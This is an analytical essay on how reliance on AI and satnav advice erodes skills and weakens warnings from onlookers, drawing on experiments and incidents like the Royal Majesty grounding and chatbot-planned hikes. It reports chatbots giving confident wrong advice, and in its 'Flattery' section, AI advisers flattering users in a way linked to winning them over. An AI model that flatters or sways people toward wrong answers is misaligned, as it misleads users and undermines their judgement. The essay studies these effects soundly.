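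The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was largest on the debugging questions, where people had to find what was wrong with a piece of code. A colleague who glances at someone else's program needs the same skill. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

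Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may just have been keener to learn.

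This is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI without learning what the task would normally teach them. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how long the gap lasts, and the AI group might have caught up within a week. The assistant was also much weaker than current ones. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user.

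Employers who want beginners to practise without AI may have trouble enforcing this. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Programmers who learn with AI now will be reviewing other people's code in ten years, but nobody knows how much they will have failed to learn. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing measurements can't settle whether AI erodes learning across a population. Usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, and experiments test independent ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking the two by testing people whose usage records are available, with their consent, and varying whether the AI gives them answers or only hints.

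### Drivers and hunters

Drivers have relied on automated advice for longer than programmers have. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had used satnav in their lives, then asked them to find objects in virtual mazes without navigation help. Those who had used satnav more noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of one of the mazes. The correlations were weak, mostly around −0.2, so satnav use accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people. Six of the eleven measures had no clear link to satnav use.

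Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satnav most in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures, including map drawing. This is the better test of whether a skill fades because it compares drivers with their own earlier results. But with only 13 drivers, one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern.

People with a poor sense of direction may also use satnav more, which would produce the same correlations without any loss of skill. Dahmani and Bohbot checked for this by asking the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and found no link between the ratings and hours of use. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability, so the check doesn't rule much out. In one maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the final test, and in the other, the ratings predicted nothing. *How is GPS used?*,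 a 2024 paper, lists several other studies, also correlational, in which people who depend on satnav are worse at learning the layout of new places.

Dahmani and Bohbot cite firmer evidence for a narrower claim: in several studies, people who followed satnav along a route learned less about it than people who used a map, had a guide or found their own way. For informal checks, knowledge of a particular route may matter more than a general sense of direction. Someone who has driven a mountain road twenty times by satnav may have little to tell a stranger who asks about it.

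The Inuit hunters of Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, had an unusual amount of this local knowledge. They navigated by the wind, snowdrifts, stars and tides, a skill that more experienced people quietly taught them over years. In the mid-1990s, people began to worry that younger hunters were depending too much on satellite navigation. Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs studied the change in a 2005 paper, and Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* quotes their remark that the receiver's answer "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment". A hunter can follow the receiver's directions to the right place and learn very little about the ice on the way.

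Satellite navigation wasn't the only cause. According to Popular Science, many of those who knew the most were already in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land. In a separate article, Aporta (2005) notes that elders lacked settings for teaching the young. Much of the knowledge might have disappeared anyway. Aporta describes one attempt to preserve it, a CD-ROM that the high school in Igloolik was trying out. The method behind it combined maps and photographs of the horizon with recordings of people describing the trails. Students can learn place names from a recording, but they presumably need to be outside to learn what dangerous ice looks like.

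### When the loss reaches onlookers

Budzyń, Pedersen, Dahmani, Shen and their colleagues all tested people who use the tool, but an onlooker may never use it. When a tourist plans a hike with a chatbot, the guide at the next table doesn't lose any knowledge. If only the people who use the tool lose skill, they will miss more of its errors and so bring more bad plans to other people, who will be as good at spotting them as before.

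That changes when the onlookers learned their own work with AI, which in most jobs will happen slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who trained with AI are a third less likely to notice a fault, and that they replace one in forty of their colleagues each year. In the earlier example, four contacts stopped about 48% of bad plans. They would stop about 45% after ten years and about 34% after forty. In the first few years, the effect would be too small for a company to detect.

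People could lose this skill much sooner where the work itself is new. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, more than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and those who used AI scored lower than those who didn't at every level of experience. If a whole team learns a new library with AI, a senior colleague who happens to see a junior's code may be no better than the junior at spotting a bug. The experiment supports the claim that experienced people learn less when they use AI, but it is an inference that colleagues then catch fewer of each other's errors.

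During a colonoscopy, a nurse in the room can often see the screen. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which doctors found adenomas in more patients when a nurse, trainee or technician was also watching. The Polish figures include every adenoma that anyone in the room spotted, so some of the drop could have come from nurses who stopped watching the screen. The study can't separate their contribution from the doctors'.

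For local knowledge, the argument is mostly conjecture. People pick up much of this knowledge while doing something else. In the past, whoever drove the tourists in Peru might have known every valley in the area from having to find the way. A driver who follows a satnav to a pin on the map doesn't need to know whether there is a canyon at the end of the road. Similarly, a pharmacy technician who has only ever loaded a robot may not know what a normal dose looks like, whereas one who has counted pills by hand does. These examples are plausible, but neither is evidence that such people now catch fewer errors.

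Some onlookers will keep their knowledge because they earn a living from it. A mountain guide, for example, needs to know the trails to keep getting customers. People who never needed the knowledge for their job are the most likely to lose it.

### If the tool always works

Losing the skill to recognize a bad plan may not matter if the tool is reliable and always available. Most people are slower at long division than their grandparents were, but this rarely hurts them because they carry a calculator everywhere.

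The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of how often a tool has to be available for its benefits to outweigh the loss of skill. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it's on, as in the pooled trials, and the Polish drop of six points when it's off is entirely real, a clinic would break even by using AI in about 43% of its procedures. A clinic that had AI nearly every day would detect adenomas in many more patients than it would have without the tool, and the occasional day without it would do little harm.

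However, Budzyń and colleagues doubt the eight-point difference, because doctors in those trials' comparison groups may have been doing worse than usual from using AI on other patients. The right comparison is with doctors who have never had the tool, and the Polish doctors did better before they had AI than they later did with it. If that isn't just a difference in patients, even a tool that never broke down wouldn't make up for the lost skill.

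Aporta notes that satellite receivers can break or freeze. A hunter whose receiver fails will probably still get home if he can read the snow. If he can't, he may be worse off than someone who never owned a receiver, because he may have gone somewhere he wouldn't have risked without it. Batteries run out and phones lose signal in less extreme places too.

The hunter knows when the receiver has stopped working, but it's harder to notice that a working tool doesn't cover what matters. A receiver with a full battery and a perfect signal shows the hunter's position to within a few metres, but not whether the ice ahead will hold. Someone who judged the receiver only by how often it broke down would call it reliable.

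An onlooker's knowledge is mostly needed when the adviser is working but its advice is wrong. More accurate advice helps in these cases, while better batteries and wider coverage don't. If bad plans become rare and mild enough, people can reasonably let some of the old skills go.

A community could also keep a few experts for emergencies. They would help when the power fails and everyone knows whom to call, but they would do much less for informal checks, because few people with a bad plan would happen to run into one. If only one contact in ten still had the knowledge in the earlier example, and the others had none, four contacts would stop about 6% of bad plans instead of 48%.

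## Why warnings are less likely to be heeded

An onlooker who spots a fault in a plan and speaks up still depends on the plan-holder to listen. The guide in Peru had to persuade two tourists who were holding a vividly detailed screenshot. If they had only heard a rumour of a canyon somewhere near Mollepata, they would have had little to give up. A chatbot supplies a name, a route and a departure time, often in the same assured tone whether or not these details are right, and an onlooker usually has only a sentence or two to counter them with. Even an official notice can fail, as with the camper who cited AI beside a "No Camping" sign.

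Most of the evidence on such warnings is indirect. It concerns how confident people become after consulting an AI and whether they are more likely to believe a machine or a person.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who know they don't know something are easy to help, because they have no answer to defend. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI reduces the number of such people. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI.

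The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Stronger models often got the details right, except for the hardest one. If the advice had been good, taking the AI's answer instead of admitting ignorance would have been sensible.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people who could consult it declined 3%.

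In the other three experiments, half the participants had money at stake. They earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3 the researchers repeated these terms before every question, and in Study 4 the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
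|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2 they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Where money affected how often people declined, the effect was about as big with AI as without. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect.

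People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was about 30 without AI and 76 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

These ratings help explain why people kept answering. Under the payment rule, answering made sense for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right, and most people with AI presumably thought so. By a rough calculation from the table, the people playing for money in Study 2 would have lost about 8 cents each over six questions without AI, and about 38 cents with it. Their losses came more from overestimating how much they knew than from carelessness about the money, so telling them to be careful may not achieve much.

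The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some of them must have given up a correct answer they would have reached alone.

However, nobody in these experiments gave a warning. The questions were all about films, the sums of money were tiny, and participants may not have been very sure of their answers. If a friend who had just watched *Momo* had told them the turtle was a different colour, many would probably have changed their answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they didn't test an AI that is usually right, which is the kind most people now use.

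### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles that people could work out for themselves. Each had a right answer that took some thought and a wrong one that came to mind first. ChatGPT was available beside each puzzle, and the researchers had secretly set it to give either the right answer or the wrong one, with a short explanation.

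In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted ChatGPT on a puzzle followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The 80% overstates ChatGPT's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure of the harm.

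People with AI were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from ChatGPT, while the others rejected 20%. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

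*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did separate out the feedback. In one of its four experiments, each student first discussed four questions with an AI that was either right every time or wrong every time. On the researchers' instructions, the same AI then argued for the wrong answer to another question, the one the student felt surest about among those they had answered correctly. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95%.

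Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation took the AI's record into account. The AI talked 67% of them out of their correct answer if it had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Talking to the AI apparently wasn't enough to show them how much to rely on it.

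A traveler is usually like the students who got no feedback, because they don't learn whether the adviser was right until they reach the place where the canyon should be. An onlooker who warns them before then is contradicting an adviser that, as far as the traveler knows, has made no mistakes.

### A person's word against a machine's

Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. Each of 263 people discussed five questions with one adviser, which was either GPT-5 or another participant. They weren't told which, though 94% of those who had GPT-5 guessed correctly. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. When the adviser disagreed with the person in the first conversation, the person ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83% of the time if the adviser was GPT-5 and 50% if it was human. Across all conversations, including those in which the two agreed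 from the start, the figures were 83% and 65%.

Unlike a mountain guide, the human advisers had no special knowledge of the subject, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of their conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. A local expert would surely do better than these advisers, but a passer-by with a vague feeling that something is wrong might not.

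In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. Human advisers changed participants' minds in 65% of cases when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. A human adviser who was right was therefore about as persuasive as an AI that was wrong. But each participant heard only one adviser, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would believe the human or the AI if they heard both.

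The AI's advantage may come more from how it argues than from extra trust in machines. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people received advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The advice changed people's opinions by similar amounts under either label.

People who have heard from an AI still respond to disagreement. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's verdicts, which were right on 15 of the reviews. Some also saw another person's verdicts, without reasons. Those who saw the second opinion followed the AI less often when it was wrong, especially if the other person tended to disagree with the AI.

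Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a warning, and the result is fairly encouraging because a stranger's bare opinion led some people to reject a wrong answer. But people also rejected the AI's answer more often when it was right, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The AI judged three times as many reviews correctly as incorrectly, so people had more chances to reject a right answer than a wrong one. An onlooker who objects to every AI-made plan could therefore do as much harm as good.

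In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI, and it had similar effects. In a third, people could ask for a second opinion. People who asked for one followed the AI's wrong answers less often without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the other person usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may be better able to use it than people who get one they didn't want, and most onlookers' warnings are unwanted.

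In medicine, most people say they would side with a human over an AI. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* asked 229 patients whose diagnosis they would follow if a doctor and an AI disagreed. Two-thirds chose the doctor, 3% chose the AI and a quarter were undecided. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, a growing body of research finds that people prefer doctors' medical advice to AI's and are more inclined to follow it. One proposed reason is that they doubt an algorithm can account for what is unique about them. These findings may not extend to warnings from a stranger at the next table, who lacks a doctor's title and access to the patient's file. The 229 patients were also answering a hypothetical question, and people may behave differently when they have a persuasive AI reply on their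 phone.

According to Shaw and Nave's summary of earlier work, people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, but in structured tasks they frequently prefer its judgement to a person's. The experiment with human and AI advisers fits these findings. In the last conversation, an AI that had been right every time changed the minds of 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time changed the minds of 55%. A good record made no significant difference for human advisers.

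An onlooker might therefore do better to point out one plain mistake than to call the whole plan bad. If a hiker sees on a map that the chatbot put a village in the wrong valley, they have a reason to doubt the rest of the route too. This is a guess based on experiments with quiz questions. None of them gave people an AI's plan and then had a bystander tell them it was wrong, and we haven't found an experiment that did.

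### How much more confidence could matter

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the surer people were of their answer, the less often they changed it in response to an adviser. In the experiment that included human advisers, the odds that people changed their minds fell by about a fifth for each extra ten points of confidence.

That figure allows a very rough estimate. In the film experiment, access to AI raised average confidence by 46 points. If those points had the same effect as ordinary confidence, they would cut the odds that someone heeds a warning to about a third. In the invented example from the first section, the chance that the plan-holder heeds a warning (h) was 0.75, or odds of three to one. It would fall to about 0.5, or even odds. Four contacts would then stop about 34% of bad plans instead of 48%, and the adviser would have to cut the rate of bad plans from 10%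 to about 8% to leave the plan-holder no worse off.

The estimate combines two experiments on different questions, and confidence gained from an AI may be easier to shake than confidence in one's own knowledge. It also assumes that people were as unsure beforehand as they were about the film details. Someone already certain of a bad plan has little confidence left to gain, so an AI's agreement changes h less.

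### Flattery

An AI can also make its user feel clever. Jones and colleagues had a model label their 3,563 conversations, and checked its labels against those of human readers. They tested 14 features, including mathematical arguments and appeals to authority, and flattery had the most consistent association with changing someone's mind. The odds of a changed mind were about 1.5 times as high when the adviser flattered the person, and about 2.5 times as high when the flattery came in the adviser's opening message.

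Advisers may flatter people who are already starting to agree. The researchers tried to address this by analysing opening messages separately and accounting for what the person had written first, but nobody assigned advisers to flatter or not, so the cause remains uncertain.

In the comparison with human advisers, the AI flattered people more, and its flattery was more common when it agreed with the person. This is awkward for onlookers, because a warning is unflattering. Someone who has just read that their itinerary is thoughtful and ambitious has to hear from a stranger that part of it doesn't exist. The stranger can say so politely, but can't easily praise the plan.

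### Experts who exaggerate

Experts who expect to compete with a chatbot may change what they say. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who gives someone a number without knowing whether that person will also consult an AI. The adviser knows roughly what the AI's number will be and wants the person's final number to be as close as possible to a target, such as the true value.

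Suppose a guide knows that a hike takes eight hours, but a chatbot says four. The hiker has no prior opinion and averages whatever estimates they hear. If they have asked the chatbot, an honest "eight" from the guide leaves them expecting six hours, and the guide would have to say twelve for them to expect eight. But a hiker who hasn't asked the chatbot would then expect the hike to take twelve hours.

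In the model, the guide does best to add a fraction of the gap between the true value and the chatbot's. For a hiker who trusts both sources equally, that fraction is

q / (4(1 − q) + q)

where q is the probability that the hiker consults the chatbot. If q is one half, the fraction is 0.2, and the guide should say 8.8 hours. The hiker then expects 8.8 hours without the chatbot or 6.4 with it. Both are wrong, although the average squared error is a little smaller than if the guide had said eight. The problem disappears only when the guide knows whether the hiker has asked.

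In the model, listeners are assumed to take the guide's number at face value. In practice, hikers who learn that guides exaggerate would start to discount what guides tell them, including the warnings that aren't exaggerated. A guide would lose less trust by asking whether the hiker has consulted a chatbot and what it answered.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first guess. This suggests people blend advice more than they choose a single source, at least when the advice is a number. A warning that a canyon doesn't exist is harder to blend, because there is no sensible halfway point between going and not going.

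### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. It ran aground near the island of Nantucket the next evening with 1,509 people on board, after several people had seen signs that it was off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

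Less than an hour after the ship left port, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver chirped for about a second and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading. Small letters on its screen showed the change, but the officers didn't notice them. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. Over the next 33 hours, the ship drifted about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

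The officers' routine checks all depended on the same faulty source. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the position from the satellite receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the receiver and the autopilot disagreed by more than 200 metres, but by then both were doing dead reckoning from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. A separate radio-based system was giving the right position when the ship ran aground. The second officer, who had the last watch, thought of it as a backup in case the satellite receiver failed, and didn't use it to check the receiver.

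During the last three hours, other people had several chances to catch the error.

| Time | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| About 19:30 | The captain asked about the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer said the ship had passed it, but not that he had been unable to confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy. | Seeing: the captain didn't learn of the doubt |
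| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. | Heeding |
| Soon afterwards | The captain visited the bridge. Nobody told him about the lights. | Speaking up |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Two fishing boats called the ship by radio but never told it in English that it was off course. | Speaking up |
| About 21:45 and 22:00 | The captain asked about the next buoy. The second officer said he had seen it, which was untrue. | Seeing: the captain got false information |
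| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. | Heeding |

The ship hit the shoal at about 22:25. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Reporting lights was the lookouts' job, so their reports were a formal check. They seem to have reported only what they saw and left the second officer to work out what it meant. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and usually out of sight from there. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, a chart would have shown the second officer that there should be no shallow water where the lookout had seen it.

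The second officer had not seen the buoy, but he told the captain he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and perhaps the radar hadn't picked up the buoy. The investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". Because the map clearly showed the ship in its lane, he could explain each contrary sign separately, even though the missing buoy and the red lights together were good evidence that the map was wrong.

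The fishing crews had no duty to watch the ship, so they came closest to making an informal check. One of them had been following it on radar for half an hour. At 20:42 the *Sao Marcos* called in English for the "cruise boat" and got no answer. The two crews then discussed the ship in Portuguese, and one remarked, "He is very wrong." Someone interrupted in English to ask them to change channel because that one was for distress calls. At 20:45 the other boat, the *Rachel E*, called the cruise ship twice in English and gave a latitude and longitude, but not the reason for the call. A minute later one of the crews wondered whether anybody on the ship's bridge was paying attention, and the two crews said goodbye.

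The fishermen later explained that they had meant to tell the ship it was somewhere large cruise ships rarely go. The Coast Guard thought the call didn't sound urgent and wouldn't have alerted the second officer, or its own radio operator, to any danger. The crews had done the first two steps of a check very well, but had done the third only among themselves.

The crews identified the ship in their call by its position, but they couldn't have known that its officers believed it was many miles farther east. Even an officer who listened carefully could have thought the call was for another ship. It isn't clear that anyone on the bridge was listening. A company spokesperson said the person who broke in was possibly the second officer, but the investigators couldn't confirm it.

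The Royal Majesty had 1990s navigation equipment, not modern AI, and its display showed only a position, without arguments or reassurance. The NTSB also blamed poor training and the design of the equipment, and the second officer had been standing watches alone for only about three weeks. Another officer with the same display might have checked a chart. Officers also ignored lookouts long before satellite navigation.

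When the fishing crews gave up, the ship was still more than an hour and a half from running aground. One sentence in English saying that the ship was far west of the traffic lanes would have given the second officer something definite to check. He might still have trusted the map, as he did when the lookouts reported the lights.

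## What the record of lost drivers and hikers shows

If machine advice weakens informal checks, more travellers should get stuck on cliffs or turn up for festivals that aren't taking place. Drivers have followed satnav for decades and hikers have begun to plan with chatbots. Newspapers often report on both when they get lost.

Nobody keeps an official list of accidents that satnav helped to cause. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues asked police forces and safety agencies in the United States and Germany for one, then built their own from news reports for *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017). Public health researchers use the same method for rare events that no agency counts, such as murder-suicides.

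They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeat reports left 158 stories, each about a different incident. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science coded the stories for features such as the type and severity of the incident, the weather, and whether the driver was distracted or a local. Both coded the same 40 stories first, and they agreed well enough to divide up the rest.

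The incidents killed 52 people, but more than half of the incidents involved no death or serious injury. In one of these, a group of skiers set off for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived at Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

The coders could tell what had gone wrong with the technology in 120 of the stories. In 64 of these, the device had missing or wrong information about a road, most often its width or surface (30 stories) or the height of a bridge (17). Unclear instructions played a part in 18 stories, and the choice of route in another 18. In one of those, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" through rural Nevada, which included a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The other 20 stories involved wrong destinations, misplaced addresses and faulty maps.

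Locals often have the information the satnavs lacked. Someone who lives beside a dirt road knows what it's like after a week of rain. Among incidents where the coders could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This is weak evidence that satnav users go without local advice they would once have had to ask for, because people use satnav most in unfamiliar places and the coders couldn't tell whether the driver was local in 37% of incidents. The study also left out drivers who got lost with a paper map, so it can't show whether satnav made getting lost more common.

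### Passengers, signs and locals

The features that Lin and colleagues describe don't include anything about other people. They don't count how many drivers had a passenger, passed a warning sign or spoke to anyone on the way, or how often someone objected to the route.

A few of the stories mention such people in passing. The couple in Nevada were travelling together. A British couple and their children spent four days stranded on a muddy road in the Australian outback, and five men drove together onto the grounds of a nuclear power plant. Having company didn't prevent these mistakes, perhaps because a passenger in a strange place usually knows only what the driver knows. The British family thought their satnav had found them a good shortcut.

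Traffic signs also failed to correct some drivers. A Belgian woman who meant to drive to a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia, despite passing traffic signs in several languages. Another driver ignored a "Yield" sign because the screen showed "go straight", and hit a cyclist. Witnesses often appear in the reports, but mostly they wonder afterwards how the driver could have failed to notice.

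In many of the incidents, an onlooker had little chance to help. The last column of this table is a guess based on the type of incident and isn't part of the study's coding.

| Type of incident | Number | Who could have warned the driver in time |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90 | Usually only a passenger, with seconds to spare |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | Passengers, and often people along the way |
| Long detour | 25 | Passengers, and people along the way |
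| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | A passenger, or other drivers flashing their lights |
| Trespassing | 5 | A passenger, or someone at the entrance |

By this count, only about a third of the incidents (the strandings and detours) gave anyone outside the car much time to speak up. Some crashes also began with a bad plan, such as sending a tall truck under a low bridge, which a colleague who knew the road could have caught before the truck left. But nearly half of the deadly incidents involved a distracted driver, and advice from a local at the last petrol station would not have stopped someone from zooming in on a map while driving.

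The study also can't show how often passengers do catch errors, because newspapers don't report near misses, such as when a passenger shouts in time to stop a driver from turning onto a railway line.

### Three climbers and a sheriff's dispatcher

Hikers planning a trip with a chatbot have more time to talk to other people than drivers approaching a junction do. At the end of August 2026, three novice climbers from Roseville, California, camped at 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta and left for the summit at 3 am. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) reports that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini chatbot for route information and packing advice. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

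The three climbers planned on an eight-hour ascent. Climbers on Shasta should turn back if they haven't reached the summit by noon, but they kept going and got there at about 7 pm. On the way down in the dark, one of them injured a knee, and they got stuck in a steep canyon. Rangers reached them in the morning.

The sheriff's office advises climbers to call the local ranger station before a trip. A ranger would presumably have mentioned the noon rule and asked how much water the three were taking. ABC News and the other reports don't mention such a call, so Gemini may have replaced it. But the three might not have called anyone even without Gemini. In Peterson's *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (2026), Nick Meyers, who runs the climbing and avalanche centre on Shasta, says plenty of people arrive without doing any research. He gave these three credit for trying, but thought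 "they kind of turned their brains off".

They did ask one person for directions, the sheriff's dispatcher, whom they phoned an hour into the descent, but they still lost the route. They had packed too little and were by then eight hours past the turnaround time. A dispatcher also can't see which gully a caller is looking at. A conversation before the trip could have prevented much of this, but a call at 8 pm could do little more than help them get down.

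### A camper and a map

Meyers also described two smaller cases from the same summer. *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a young woman camped in a closed area on the south side of Shasta despite clear "no camping" signs. She told rangers that ChatGPT had said she could camp there and, in Peterson's account, insisted that she had a right to.

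Of the 2026 cases, this one most resembles the problem of people not heeding warnings, since she trusted the chatbot's answer over a sign at the site. But people camped beside such signs long before chatbots existed, and what someone tells a ranger afterwards may be an excuse. A ranger who had met her before she pitched the tent might have persuaded her where the sign didn't, because a ranger can explain why the area is closed and answer objections.

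The other visitor was a man with a map printed from ChatGPT. Meyers told the San Francisco Chronicle that the map was "not even close to accurate", and Barmann adds that it showed made-up routes and wrong place names. Peterson writes that the man was wandering at a trailhead and that his map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain.

This check probably worked, though neither account reports what the man did next. He showed the map to a ranger who knew the mountain and saw at once that it was wrong. A ranger's job includes keeping visitors safe, but no rule requires visitors to show a ranger their map, so the check was at least partly informal. Printing the map may have helped, since a sheet of paper is easier for others to notice than a chat on a phone. Like the case of the canyon in Peru, this one is public because the person who spotted the error talked to a reporter.

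### The teenager on Crown Mountain

In early October 2026, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain, near Vancouver, on a climbing route called the Widowmaker Arete. *Teenager rescued from B.C.’s ‘Widowmaker’ after getting stranded using AI instructions* (Paracy, 2026) reports that the volunteer team North Shore Rescue said Anthropic's chatbot Claude had guided him to the wrong place. According to an early report, *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026), he asked Claude for a route at the top of the gondola and Claude sent him off course.

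Two days later, Haro published the teenager's own version in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn’t to Blame* (2026). In it, the teenager doesn't blame Claude. He says he spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and accidentally turned onto an unmarked route on the mountain. IT之家's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, gives a third version, in which he had climbed Crown before, used Claude to look for a new route, and mistook the Widowmaker for Crown Couloir, the gully he meant to climb.

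The rescue team was describing a conversation it hadn't taken part in, and the teenager, who had been widely mocked, had reason to defend himself. If his account is right, the error happened on the mountain rather than in the plan. Anyone who approved the plan at home would not have seen him take the wrong turn, and it seems nobody was there to see it. "There's no warnings," he said. He phoned his mother from the ledge when he could no longer climb up or down.

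So no onlooker was present, and Claude may have had little to do with that. A climber who knew the mountain could have warned him beforehand that the two routes are easy to confuse. None of these reports mentions such a climber or shows whether he would have looked for one if he had planned the trip from a guidebook.

### The festival in Jurilovca

In September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, a Romanian village, for a festival of Lipovan borscht that wasn't taking place that year. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes the mayor, who asked ChatGPT about the festival and was told it was on that weekend. This doesn't show how many of the visitors had asked ChatGPT. According to Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026), the false news started on social media and ChatGPT confirmed it afterwards.

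These tourists had plenty of human contact, since somebody must have hired the coaches and sold the seats. The headline of DCNews' *Sute de turiști au ajuns la un Festival al Borșului Lipovenesc* (2026) blames travel agencies as well as ChatGPT. A phone call to the town hall would have revealed the error. If the agencies relied on the same false posts as their customers, asking an agent would have added no protection.

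ChatGPT may still have made things worse by reassuring people who had doubts, much as the barcode scanner reassured the nurse in San Francisco. Someone who suspected the post was false and asked ChatGPT would have got what looked like a second source. The people who knew better were in Jurilovca. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) deals with what the mayor, Eugen Ion, did after the visitors had already made the trip.

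### More AI, but not clearly more rescues

Of these five cases, only the climb on Shasta looks much like one where a chatbot replaced a conversation with a person, and even that is uncertain. Rescue totals could also show an effect, but so far they haven't obviously risen.

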